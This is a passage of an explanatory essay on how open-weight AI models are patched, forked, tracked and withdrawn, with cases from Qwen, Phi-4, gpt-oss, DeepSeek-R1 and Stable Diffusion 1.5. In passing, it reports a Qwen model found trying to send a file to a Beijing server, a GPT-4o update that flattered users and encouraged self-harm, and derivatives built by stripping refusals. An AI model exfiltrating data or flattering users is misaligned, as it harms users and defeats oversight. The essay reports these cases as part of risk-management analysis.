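Rebuilding also has a looser meaning for models than for software. Debian can build most of its packages twice and get identical files, but two training runs with the same data and settings usually produce different weights, because of small differences in hardware and in the order of calculations. Lin and colleagues ask only that a second run reach similar test scores. A successor could rebuild a model that matches the original's scores but would have to test it again, because it might behave differently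 in cases the scores don't cover.

*Project Greenhouse* aims to show that a small group can train a model without anyone else's weights. Lin and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, built a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. They trained it from scratch on public data, did most of the experiments on "no more than a handful of GPUs", and got results competitive with rerankers built from open-weight models. This is encouraging for safety tools, many of which are also small models with one narrow job. It is much weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because the researchers call it unrealistic to compete with an industry laboratory across reasoning, coding and other tasks.

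Publishing everything therefore removes the obstacle of secrecy but not cost. The Swiss consortium used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at a time to train the larger version of Apertus, and hardly anyone has the machines to repeat the run, even though everyone is allowed to. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction between openness, meaning whether people can get the materials, and sovereignty, their word for control, and an organisation can have either without the other.

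They also make a practical case against building on other people's weights. An organisation that downloads a model can keep using it and train it further, but it can't change the mix of data in the original training or try a different structure without materials the developer may never have released. It also can't make the developer publish another version. If new releases stop, or come with unacceptable terms, the organisation may reach a "dead end".

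Organisations can often switch to another developer's model. A company that loses faith in Llama can move to Kimi or DeepSeek, though it will have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests. The argument that organisations could get stuck is strongest if several developers stop releasing weights at around the same time, or if a customer can use models only from certain countries. Lin and colleagues, who are promoting their own alternative, base their case on what could happen rather than on examples of organisations that got stuck. But something close to this happened with a large family of models in March 2026.

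### The departures from Qwen

Lin Junyang led Alibaba's Qwen team from 2022. By early 2026, Alibaba had published nearly 400 Qwen models, and other people had made over 180,000 derivatives from them, according to recodechinaai (2026) in *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?*. The Qwen team was small, with a core of slightly more than 100 people, according to Cheng in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*.

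On 4 March 2026, two days after the release of four small Qwen 3.5 models, Lin announced on X that he was leaving. Yu Bowen, who led post-training, left too, and several younger researchers reportedly resigned the same day. One team member wrote, "Qwen is nothing without its people." The timeline by Caixin Global (2026) shows that Hui Binyuan, who led the work on coding models, had already left in January, though some reports included him in the March departures.

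Nobody has confirmed why Lin left. Alibaba was splitting his team into separate groups for different stages of training, which would have reduced his role. It had also recruited a researcher from Google DeepMind who took over post-training. The team was short of chips, and employees asked managers why Alibaba's cloud customers could get computing power more easily than the team could.

An anonymous investor quoted by Cheng guessed, without giving a calculation, that Qwen could fall six months to a year behind if the whole group left. The estimate shows that people feared losing the team's knowledge of how to make the next model. That knowledge could leave with the team, even though every weight file was safe on thousands of computers.

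Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, replied in a memo to staff on 5 March. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026), he promised to keep the open-source strategy, spend more on research and hire more people. CnTechPost also reported that Alibaba was trying to work out how much it was losing in sales by giving models away.

In June Alibaba created an AI division, Token Foundry, which answers directly to Wu. Zhou Jingren, who had taken charge after Lin, became chief scientist, and within a week TMTPost's *据报道，阿里首席科学家周靖人已提交离职申请* reported that he had handed in his resignation as well. Alibaba had not responded to the report at the time.

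Alibaba nevertheless continued to launch models. It released the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash in August, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026). On 16 November it launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights private. By 4 December it had released a much smaller model from the same family, Qwen4-35B-A3B, under a licence that lets anyone modify it and use it commercially, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

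Wu has therefore kept his promise in part. Cheng was already describing Alibaba's flagships as closed in March, so the policy may be older than the resignations, and Lin's departure may not explain it. Stan, however, presents the closed flagship as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. The largest Qwen 3.5 model that Alibaba released, in February, had 397 billion weights. Developers who want to build on the newest generation can download a 35-billion-weight model, while the flagship has 2.4 trillion weights.

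Qwen survived the loss of its leader, Lin, because Alibaba still had the data, the code, the chips and enough money to hire replacements. An unpaid open-source project that lost its key people would have had none of that support. Qwen therefore depended more on Alibaba than on Lin, who could not have continued it without the company or another wealthy backer.

Lin did start again elsewhere. Dina (2026), in *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money*, reported in August that his new company had backing from Tencent, several investment firms and a state fund. By November, TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026) reported a valuation that few software forks could hope to reach. The contributors who left Redis legally took the complete source code with them and had a fork within eight days. Lin knows more about Qwen than almost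 anyone, but he can legally take only the parts that anyone can download.

### If Alibaba had stopped

If Alibaba had closed the Qwen project in March 2026 and published nothing more, outsiders could still have hosted copies of the weights, corrected chat templates and kept the models working in new versions of vLLM and llama.cpp. Thousands of people already knew how to fine-tune Qwen. Willison had heard good reports of the 27- and 35-billion-parameter models for coding on a Mac. A university or company with more chips could have continued the training on recent text to teach the model about events after its release.

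A well-organised group might have become the accepted maintainer of Qwen, as Valkey's founders did for users who left Redis. It would have needed a new name and Hugging Face page. It would also have had to persuade the makers of popular derivatives to adopt its corrections, because existing copies would not update automatically.

That group could not have retrained Qwen 3.5 with some of the data removed. If a customer had asked whether the training data included stolen medical records, the group could not have reliably found out. It could have fine-tuned the model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but *Deep Ignorance* suggests that later users could have undone this for less than the price of a plane ticket. To produce a successor, it would have had to train a new model from scratch on new data, perhaps using Qwen's published architecture, and raise millions of dollars to do it.

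The 180,000 derivatives show that modifying weights is easy and popular, but most of their makers have never trained a large model from scratch, so the total is weak evidence of how many could take over from Alibaba. In the 2019 study of abandoned software, projects with more contributors were likewise no more likely to recover.

Users also couldn't have put much pressure on Alibaba by threatening a fork. That threat was credible to Redis's owner because its critics could do everything it did with the code. Alibaba knows that its users can't train the next Qwen, so they can only threaten to use somebody else's model. This still has some force. The newsletter recodechinaai argues that as long as DeepSeek gives away good models, other Chinese companies will find it hard to charge for worse ones. But this pressure comes from competition and would weaken if DeepSeek also kept its best models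 private, whereas Redis could still be forked even if all its rivals stopped releasing their code.

### Faulty copies survive too

Because open weights are easy to copy, a good model can outlast its developer's departure, but the developer also can't recall a bad one. Stan reports that in October the AI company Cohere tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Qwen model, in an isolated environment and found that it tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere sells competing models, so it has an interest in such a finding. If the finding is right, Alibaba can correct the model only in future releases. Anyone who has the October weights can keep using and sharing them, and may never hear of the problem.

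Old software has the same weakness. Many servers ran vulnerable versions of OpenSSL long after Heartbleed was disclosed, but their owners could install a repaired version that otherwise worked the same way. A corrected model may also change answers unrelated to the fault, so a company that has carefully tested the old model has a reason to keep it.

Some users also want behavior that the developer considers a fault. Hugging Face hosts many derivatives whose makers deliberately removed the original model's refusals, often with "uncensored" in the name. These are full forks, independent continuations that the developer did not approve and can't stop. Their makers only needed to be able to copy and modify the weights, which every open-weight release allows. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge permanently has to rebuild the model, and even then the old weights remain in circulation.

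## Patching a released model and getting the fix to its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model used in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version for everyone because all users reached the model through its servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI could publish better weights, but nobody could move existing users onto them.

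Fixing a closed model and delivering the fix are nearly the same job, but with an open-weight model, different people often do each. Neither the developer nor an outsider who writes a fix controls the copies already in use. One advantage for users is that someone who runs gpt-oss-120b keeps a working version until they decide to replace it, whereas OpenAI's faulty update reached people who had never asked for it.

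### Four kinds of fix

Who can make a fix depends mostly on which part of the release it changes.

| What changes | Who can make the fix | How to test it | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template or configuration | Anyone who can read the code | Compare the text it produces with the developer's own formatting code | Programs that expect the old format |
| Inference software | Its maintainers and contributors | Run software tests and compare results with the developer's own version | Other models that use the same code |
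| Adapter (a small set of extra weights) | Anyone with a suitable chip and good examples | Test the model's behaviour | Other skills and safeguards |
| New checkpoint | The developer, or an outsider with many chips | Test the model's behaviour all over again | Potentially anything, and makers of derivatives must redo their work |

A reviewer can check changes to templates and inference software line by line, as with any ordinary software patch. A change in weights has to be tested instead, because a model holds learned behaviour rather than explicit rules (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*).

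Testing gives weaker assurance. If a model passes all of 320 randomly chosen tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 1% of similar prompts. A popular model may answer millions of prompts, so a 1% failure rate would mean tens of thousands of bad answers a day.

An adapter changes a model's behaviour without replacing the original weights. In LoRA, the most common method, the program adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to each large table in the model. A large table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 hold 131,072 between them, or 0.8% as many. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) give a range of 0.1% to 1% for adapters in general and note that one chip can be enough to train an adapter. A user who dislikes the result can undo it simply by no longer loading the adapter.

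These four kinds do not cover faults that only a rebuild can fix, such as dangerous knowledge a model learned in its original training.

### Outsiders who correct templates and code

Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) describes several faults of the first kind in Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights that Microsoft released around the start of 2025. The configuration named the wrong marker for the end of a reply, so stray markers appeared in the model's answers. It also used the same marker as padding, the filler that makes training examples equally long. Training software ignores padding, so it would ignore the end marker too during fine-tuning, and the resulting model might never learn to stop. The chat template always opened a new turn for the model, even when the program running the model hadn't requested one.

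Unsloth supported its fixes with leaderboard scores and approving Reddit comments, which is thin evidence from a group promoting its own software. But the faults were real. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison recognised the stray markers from his own experiments, and Microsoft later added the tokenizer corrections to its official page. In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, a user thanked Microsoft but complained that the update had taken almost a month. The user wrote that by then many people had a faulty copy and "will probably never update it".

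Outsiders also find faults in the code that runs models. Unsloth had earlier worked with Google and Hugging Face on Gemma, Google's open-weight family, and with Meta on Llama. One Gemma fault was in software that stored token positions in a number format too coarse to distinguish neighbouring positions in a long text. The weights were fine, so users only needed to update the software.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it also published Harmony, a library that formats conversations exactly as the model expects, which made it easier to check chat templates for errors. Unsloth (2025) compared Harmony's output with that of the chat template most programs used. The template added extra line breaks and stray backslashes, and it labelled the model's reasoning before a tool call as a final answer. In the example Unsloth published, its corrected template matched Harmony's output exactly.

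Another developer then reported a further problem on the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, the smaller of the two models. The default template offered the model a "commentary" channel, meant for tool calls, even when the request included no tools. The developer proposed removing the channel in those cases and reported that accuracy on a tool-use benchmark rose from 1.8% to 36.6% for simple Python tasks and from 18% to 60.5% for simple Java tasks. One score fell, from 99.9% to 93.8%, on questions where the model should not call a tool. The developer explained, convincingly, that a model that fails silently will pass nearly all such questions. The developer's further claim that the old template had broken almost every task without tools goes too far, since all the figures come from one benchmark and from the person proposing the change.

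Someone else has since published *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, which combines fixes from Unsloth and the llama.cpp developers and adds checks against users inserting special markers into a prompt. A newcomer to gpt-oss therefore has to choose between several templates, most of them unofficial.

A fix may cause new problems even when anyone can read it. To stop one kind of crash, an outside developer who publishes *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* changed how Qwen models write tool requests. Alibaba had not trained the models on the new format, and vLLM's parser for Qwen could not read it. The developer restored the original format in version 16, in May 2026. A user called theliphant reported that after a template update, a compressed copy of Qwen3.6 would stop at random and print its tool requests into the conversation.

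Alibaba's official template for Qwen 3.8 then introduced new faults, according to a later copy of *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, and the same outside developer released version 22 to correct them. Users of these templates now depend on one more maintainer, who owes them nothing. They are still better off than users of abandoned software with unreadable code, because anyone can check the template, copy it and continue maintaining it.

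### Microsoft's version of DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders have also published whole new checkpoints. In April 2025, Microsoft released a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight Chinese reasoning model that refused to discuss many political topics. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the company trained the model further on about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where Microsoft considered R1 biased, and on 110,000 examples about safety and refusals from a public dataset.

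Microsoft tested the result on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 had blocked, and the new version answered 99.3% of them. It also gave harmful answers less often than the original on a set of 320 harmful requests and did about as well on general reasoning. Microsoft was testing its own model, but the tests covered possible side effects as well as the intended change. Microsoft found such a side effect in R1-1776, an earlier retrained version from the search company Perplexity, which unblocked just as many topics but had become much worse at maths problems written in Chinese.

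Few people downloaded the repaired model. Hugging Face showed 284 downloads a month for it in October 2025, and Microsoft's page showed 526 in August 2026. DeepSeek's own releases were among the most downloaded new models on Hugging Face. OpenRouter passes requests to companies that run models, and its listing *MAI DS R1* states that no provider has offered the model since 12 December 2025.

Low use may have had causes other than a preference for the original behaviour. Hardly anyone can run a model this large at home, and DeepSeek published an improved R1 in May 2025, about five weeks after Microsoft's release. Users then had to choose between Microsoft's corrections and DeepSeek's improvements, unless Microsoft repeated its work on the new version. With open-source software, Microsoft would have tried to get its changes accepted into the original project so that later versions included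 them. DeepSeek had little reason to accept these changes, because it had presumably trained R1 to avoid those topics on purpose.

### From a new checkpoint to the user

Suppose Alibaba finds that a Qwen model leaks private information from its training data, and publishes a corrected checkpoint. A law firm uses a compressed copy of a derivative that somebody else fine-tuned for legal work. The firm gets the correction only if three things happen:

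1. The person who made the legal version hears about the new checkpoint, repeats the fine-tuning on it, tests the result and publishes it.
2. Whoever made the compressed copy notices the new legal version, compresses it and uploads that.
3. The firm learns of the new copy, checks that it still works for its own documents and installs it.

If 70% of users' copies make it through each of the three stages, about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) end up with the fix. For 90% of users to get it, each stage would have to succeed almost 97% of the time. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be less even. Many people can depend on the same popular publisher of compressed copies, so they can all get the fix at once if it updates the model, or all miss it otherwise.

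Many programs refer to a library by name and version, so their developers can fetch a fix with one command once the library's maintainer publishes it. An operating system such as Debian can also replace a shared library for every program that uses it. A fine-tuned model contains an altered copy of its base model's weights, so a fix to the base model doesn't reach it automatically. The same is true of programs that contain their own copies of a library, which their developers must update separately.

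In most of the known cases, someone asked for the fix or found it by chance. In *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a user told the maker of a Phi-4 derivative without the original's refusals that Microsoft had corrected the tokenizer. The maker added the correction but had not yet had a chance to verify it. In *Qwen3.5 Tool Calling finally fixed (possibly)*, a user had struggled for some time with failing tool calls in a compressed Qwen model, even with an earlier fix from Unsloth, before happening upon another template on Reddit.

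Even a correct file on the right page may not reach users. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, can download them from Hugging Face. *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* describes a compressed copy of Google's Gemma 4 whose page displayed the full chat template, while Hugging Face sent Ollama users a much shorter one. The user who reported this found out only after noticing that many models behaved oddly.

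### Carrying fine-tuning to a new version

Much of the delay comes from repeating the fine-tuning. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried to avoid this with simple arithmetic:

new fine-tuned model ≈ new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base)

The calculation treats every weight separately. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 in the old base to 0.53, the difference is 0.03. If the same weight is 0.48 in the new base, adding the difference gives 0.51. An ordinary computer with enough memory can do this without training data.

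Adding the old fine-tuning to the new base gives the same result as taking the old derivative and adding the developer's changes from the old base to the new one. This makes the method the closest thing to applying a software patch to a derivative. Anyone with the weights of both bases and the old derivative can do it, so an outsider could update a derivative that its maker has abandoned, if the licence allows this.

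The researchers took the difference between Meta's base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.0, with 8 billion weights, and added it to the Llama 3.1 base. They compared the result with Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (all scores are percentages):

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the 3.0 difference added | Meta's fine-tuned 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
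| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

The method enabled the new base model to follow instructions without any training, but it closed only about a third of the gap in competition maths and slightly lowered the general knowledge score. Meta had probably improved its fine-tuning for 3.1, and the older difference could not include those improvements.

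A second experiment more closely resembles the situation of someone who maintains a derivative. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.0 separately on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, and carried each change over to Llama 3.1. On a general knowledge test, the Turkish score rose from 27.7% to 43.2% and the Malagasy score from 27.6% to 32.3%. The Sinhala score fell from 33% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned older model.

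To learn when the method works, the researchers tested it on five checkpoints that Ai2 saved while training one OLMo model. The first three came from the main stage of training, and the last two from a later stage with better data. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same maths problems, then added the resulting weight difference to each of the other checkpoints. With the fourth checkpoint's difference, the fifth scored 77.1% on school maths, slightly more than the 75.5% it reached through direct fine-tuning. Adding the first checkpoint's difference lowered the fifth's score from 65.5% to 19.6%.

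The method needs two versions that are close to each other. It works best when mixing the two sets of weights in any proportion still produces a good model, a property called linear mode connectivity. The new base must also be fairly capable already, and the two versions must have the same structure so that each difference can be added to a matching weight. A small correction to an existing model would usually meet these conditions, but a new generation with a different design would not.

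A failed transfer can still be a useful starting point. After further fine-tuning, the collapsed model reached 78.6%, more than it would have without the transfer. The maker of a derivative therefore gets a better model, but has to do the training that the transfer was meant to avoid.

The tests covered maths, science, general knowledge and following instructions, but not whether a correction in the new base survives when the old fine-tuning's changes are added to it. The correction might be lost if the old fine-tuning had changed the same behaviour, and in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments even unrelated fine-tuning broke an added safeguard. The maker of a derivative should therefore test for the original fault again after the transfer, even if the other scores are good.

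### Which version is it?

Before updating a model, users need to know which version they have and what it came from. Many software projects number their releases so that going from 2.4.0 to 2.4.1 means a small correction, while going to 3.0.0 means that programs built for the old version may stop working. Models have no such common system. Koohjani and Costa (2025), in *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models in Open-Source Software*, cite an analysis of more than 52,000 models on Hugging Face in which 40.87% of updates to weight files were not reflected in the model's name. Two people can therefore report different behaviour from what appears to be the same model.

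Hugging Face records every change to a page as a commit, and a careful user can tell a program to download one particular commit. This protects the user from unexpected changes, but the user also won't receive corrections until they choose a newer commit.

Many developers keep training code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face, so they have two places to update. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) studied 325 model families containing 904 models in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream...*. In 39.4% of the families, the most common pattern, activity on the two platforms overlapped little, and one often went quiet while work continued on the other. Changes on GitHub took about 16 days on average to appear on Hugging Face.

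A developer put an Indonesian language model on Hugging Face in June 2020. In July and August, the developer updated the model's GitHub repository, revising the description, correcting model names and adding a training script. The developer changed nothing on Hugging Face until late September, and then copied over only a few of these changes.

The researchers compared when changes were made in the two places, not what the changes were, so the 39.4% is not a count of models with missing fixes. They consider their figures a minimum for the real gap, but much of the work on GitHub concerned training code, and improving that code does not change weights that are already public. The study does show that many developers have no routine for keeping the two places in sync, which makes it easy to forget an important fix.

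Users of a derivative have to check its base model as well as its version number, because the fault may be in the base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to attack a base model work better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts designed against unrelated models. A warning about a base model is therefore relevant to all its derivatives.

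Few people trace a model that far. In the 2026 survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 27.9% of people who publish models, and 31.4% of those who use them in software, looked beyond a model's immediate parent. The true proportions may be lower, because well under a tenth of the people invited took part, and those who did probably care more than most about the subject. The law firm in the earlier example would find the legal version one step back from its compressed copy, but would have to look two steps back to find Qwen and Alibaba's warning.

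If the maker of a derivative doesn't name its parent, outsiders can sometimes guess the parent by comparing the two models' answers. But similar answers don't show which model came first, so the comparison can't establish whether a fault passed from one to the other.

It is uncertain how far known faults have spread this way. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found that 136 of them had been used as the base for other models, producing 419 derivatives. The paper may be right to conclude that derivation can considerably amplify the impact of a single vulnerable model, but fewer than 1% of the flagged models had any declared derivatives. The count leaves out derivatives that don't list their parent model, so the real number is higher by an unknown amount.

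### How use restrictions fade

Makers of derivatives are supposed to pass on conditions of use as well as corrections. Some developers forbid uses such as surveillance or weapons, and expect these conditions to bind anyone who uses a derivative. A derivative inherits its parent's abilities through the weights, but its page shows the restrictions only if its maker copies the licence or mentions it there.

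Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected 2,142,823 model pages from Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between parent models and their derivatives. They traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with use restrictions, going up to ten generations down.

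The share of descendants with visible evidence of a restriction halved every 1.31 generations. The fitted curve is:

share remaining after *h* generations = 0.5^(*h* / 1.31)

This gives about 59% after one generation, 35% after two and 20% after three. The researchers also tested whether an outsider could tell from public information which conditions applied to a model. This was possible for 38% of models after one generation. The share recovered somewhat over the next few generations, then dropped to 9% at the seventh. The researchers call this the "governance horizon", the first generation at which fewer than 20% of models pass.

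The restrictions may still apply in law after the evidence has gone, but users can no longer find out about them. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences are lost even more often when models are built into applications, with AI-specific licences surviving only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application.

The way licences pass from models to their derivatives is indirect evidence about patches. Corrections might spread even less reliably than licences, because copying a licence takes a minute while remaking a derivative can take days. On the other hand, people usually want a correction, whereas they have a reason to drop a licence restriction they find inconvenient. Nobody seems to have tested this properly by following a large number of model fixes through several generations of derivatives.

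Xu and colleagues also looked at software on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages. Starting from packages with the strictest open-source licences, they scored how restrictive the licences of dependent packages were. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed roughly level. They conclude that the collapse among models comes from how people reuse them, not from openness in general. This is plausible, because a Python package lists the packages it needs in a form that other programs can read. But the comparison is weaker than they suggest, because it uses a different measure for each site, and the software lost about as much in the first step as the models did.

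In their simulations, if Hugging Face filled in missing licences by copying them from a model's ancestors, the horizon would not move until the rule covered at least half of the pages with missing information. Many families have no ancestor with a clear licence to copy. If Hugging Face instead required a licence on each page, and treated a model as restricted when neither its maker nor any ancestor had stated one, the horizon would move from seven generations to an average of about 20 at 75% enforcement, though results varied widely between runs.

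A hub that enforced similar declarations about parent models could warn the makers of derivatives when someone finds a fault in the base model, but each maker would still have to correct their own weights.

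## Withdrawing a model that has already been downloaded

A developer that can't correct a model, or can't get the correction to most users, may try to withdraw it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2, a family of language models, about a day after publishing it, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and the licence let them redistribute the files, so copies soon reappeared on Hugging Face and the models remained publicly available.

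### Five acts called revocation

Removing files from an official page is one of at least five acts that people call revoking a model.

| Act | Who can do it | What it reaches | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the official files | The developer or the hub | New downloads from the official page | Downloaded copies and re-uploads |
| Removing re-uploads | Each uploader or the hub | Copies that somebody has found on that hub | Copies on other sites and private machines |
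| Ending the licence | The developer, if the licence allows it | The legal right to use or share the model | The files, and use by people who ignore the licence |
| Cancelling a signature | The keyholders | Programs that check signatures against a current list | Programs that don't check, and machines that stay offline |
| Ordering users to stop | A court, regulator or employer | People and companies under its authority | Users abroad and users nobody knows about |

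Removing the official files mostly affects new users, but it can also interrupt existing services. Some servers download their model again each time they start, so they fail at their next restart. Servers that load the model from a local copy are unaffected.

A hub can find exact re-uploads automatically, because identical files have identical hashes. Compressed and fine-tuned copies have different hashes, so the hub can find them only if uploaders label them honestly or if it compares the weights.

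Many licences can't be ended at will. The Apache licence, which Microsoft used for WizardLM-2, is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. Meta's Llama licence lets the company terminate the agreement if a user breaks the rules, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta first has to learn of the breach, and it may not know who the user is.

To cancel a signature, keyholders can sign a new list that leaves out the bad file. If a release needs three signatures, changing the list normally needs three as well. Cancelling a signature has little effect on models so far, because checking signatures is still mostly a manual step.

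Deletion orders work best when the regulator knows who holds the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Everalbum had not published those models. A regulator that wanted everyone to delete a popular open-weight model would first have to find the people who had it.

Software registries offer a milder option than deletion. On PyPI, the Python package site, a maintainer can "yank" a faulty release. Installers then skip that release unless a user requests its exact version number, so existing projects that specify it don't suddenly break. Yanking doesn't remove copies that are already installed.

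Yanking a Python package release marks it as one to avoid. This is useful because most Python users install packages with programs that recognise the mark, and because another version will usually do the same job. Models have no widely used equivalent. A warning on a model's official page won't reach someone who downloads a compressed copy from another page, and the nearest replacement may behave differently.

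### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to images on the web, with captions, for training image models. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 of its entries appeared to lead to child sexual abuse material. Outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset offline as the findings came out.

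Eight months later, LAION published a cleaned version, having used records from child-protection organisations to remove 2,236 links. Anyone who had the old list could compare it with the new one and delete the same entries. LAION could not make them do this, but it had given them a reason and a practical way to do it.

Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. One was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway had published on Hugging Face in October 2022. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on it, where feasible, unless somebody had added safeguards.

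In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its other models from Hugging Face without giving a public reason. Other users uploaded copies within days. The documentation for Hugging Face's own image-generation library later directed readers to one of these copies, on a page whose maintainers state that they have no connection with Runway.

The model's licence allowed these copies because it grants an irrevocable right to redistribute the weights. It also requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model" and reserves the publisher's right to restrict misuse remotely. Runway had no way to exercise that right because downloaded weights don't connect to the publisher's servers. It is also unclear what "the latest version" means once the publisher has removed every version.

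Runway's silence probably made the copies more acceptable. People who uploaded them could reasonably believe they were preserving an abandoned model that thousands of derivatives and tools depended on. If Runway had published a specific safety reason, Hugging Face would have had stronger grounds for removing the copies too.

### What a recall could mean under the AI Act

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to meet its duties under the Act. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can make binding any commitments the provider offers there. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over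 these models began on 2 August 2026.

The Act defines "recall" for AI systems, such as a finished product that contains a model, but not for models themselves. The term covers any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. This definition suits weights badly, because sending a file back doesn't remove it from the user's machine, and the developer can't disable a copy on someone else's machine.

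A recall of open weights would therefore probably combine several weaker steps. The developer could remove the official files, ask hubs to remove re-uploads, publish the hashes of the affected files so operators could recognise them, and offer a replacement. Car makers can use registration records to contact owners about faulty brakes, but the publisher of an open-weight model may have little more than a download count. Since the definition concerns a measure's aim, a developer might comply even if most copies stayed in use.

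Article 93 also applies only to providers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Most people who publish compressed copies presumably don't change the model enough to become providers. To stop them, the Commission would need another law or the hub's cooperation.

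Researchers are working on ways to make a true recall possible. Tse and colleagues describe early schemes that encrypt a model's weights and let it run only after authorised decryption. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. Such schemes would also create a new dependence on the developer. If the company closed and its key service shut down, every legitimate copy could stop working.

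### Chinese models in American companies

Some US politicians want American companies to stop using Chinese open-weight models before the models become hard to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on the subject on 20 November. In a seven-month investigation, the committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

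The committees' chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen warn that removing such technology "takes years" and costs billions. Smalley reports this as a forecast for AI models, though the chairmen estimate more specifically that replacing a model's derivatives "can take months of work".

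The comparison with Huawei's equipment makes replacing a model seem harder than it is. Engineers had to visit cell towers to remove that equipment, while a company that runs Kimi through vLLM could load another model the same day. The company would then have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, so the full replacement could plausibly take months.

Finding the models is harder, as the chairmen point out. People can rename a model, adapt it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A company that keeps good records could probably comply with a ban within months, but one that unknowingly bought software containing a Chinese model might still be using it years later.

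The chairmen also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction could cut American companies off from future versions, but it wouldn't take away the weights they already have.

A ban would have even less effect on criminals, who are unlikely to delete a model because a regulator orders it. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

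### The hub as a central switch

Hugging Face comes closest to having central control over open-weight models, because it can stop a large share of new downloads at once. It can disable an official page, search for exact copies and close accounts that keep uploading them. Tse and colleagues describe hubs and the companies that run models as "the main remaining levers" after a release.

In June 2022 the model hub Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from a hateful message board. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times.

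Besides Hugging Face, sites such as GitHub and Alibaba's ModelScope distribute models, and people can share the files directly. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that tracing or destroying every copy of a dangerous model is almost impossible. But many users look only on Hugging Face, so removing a model there would at least keep it from people who aren't determined to find it.

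Central control also makes the hub's security more important. Attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so its customers can't assume that this control will always work or that only the company's staff could use it.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

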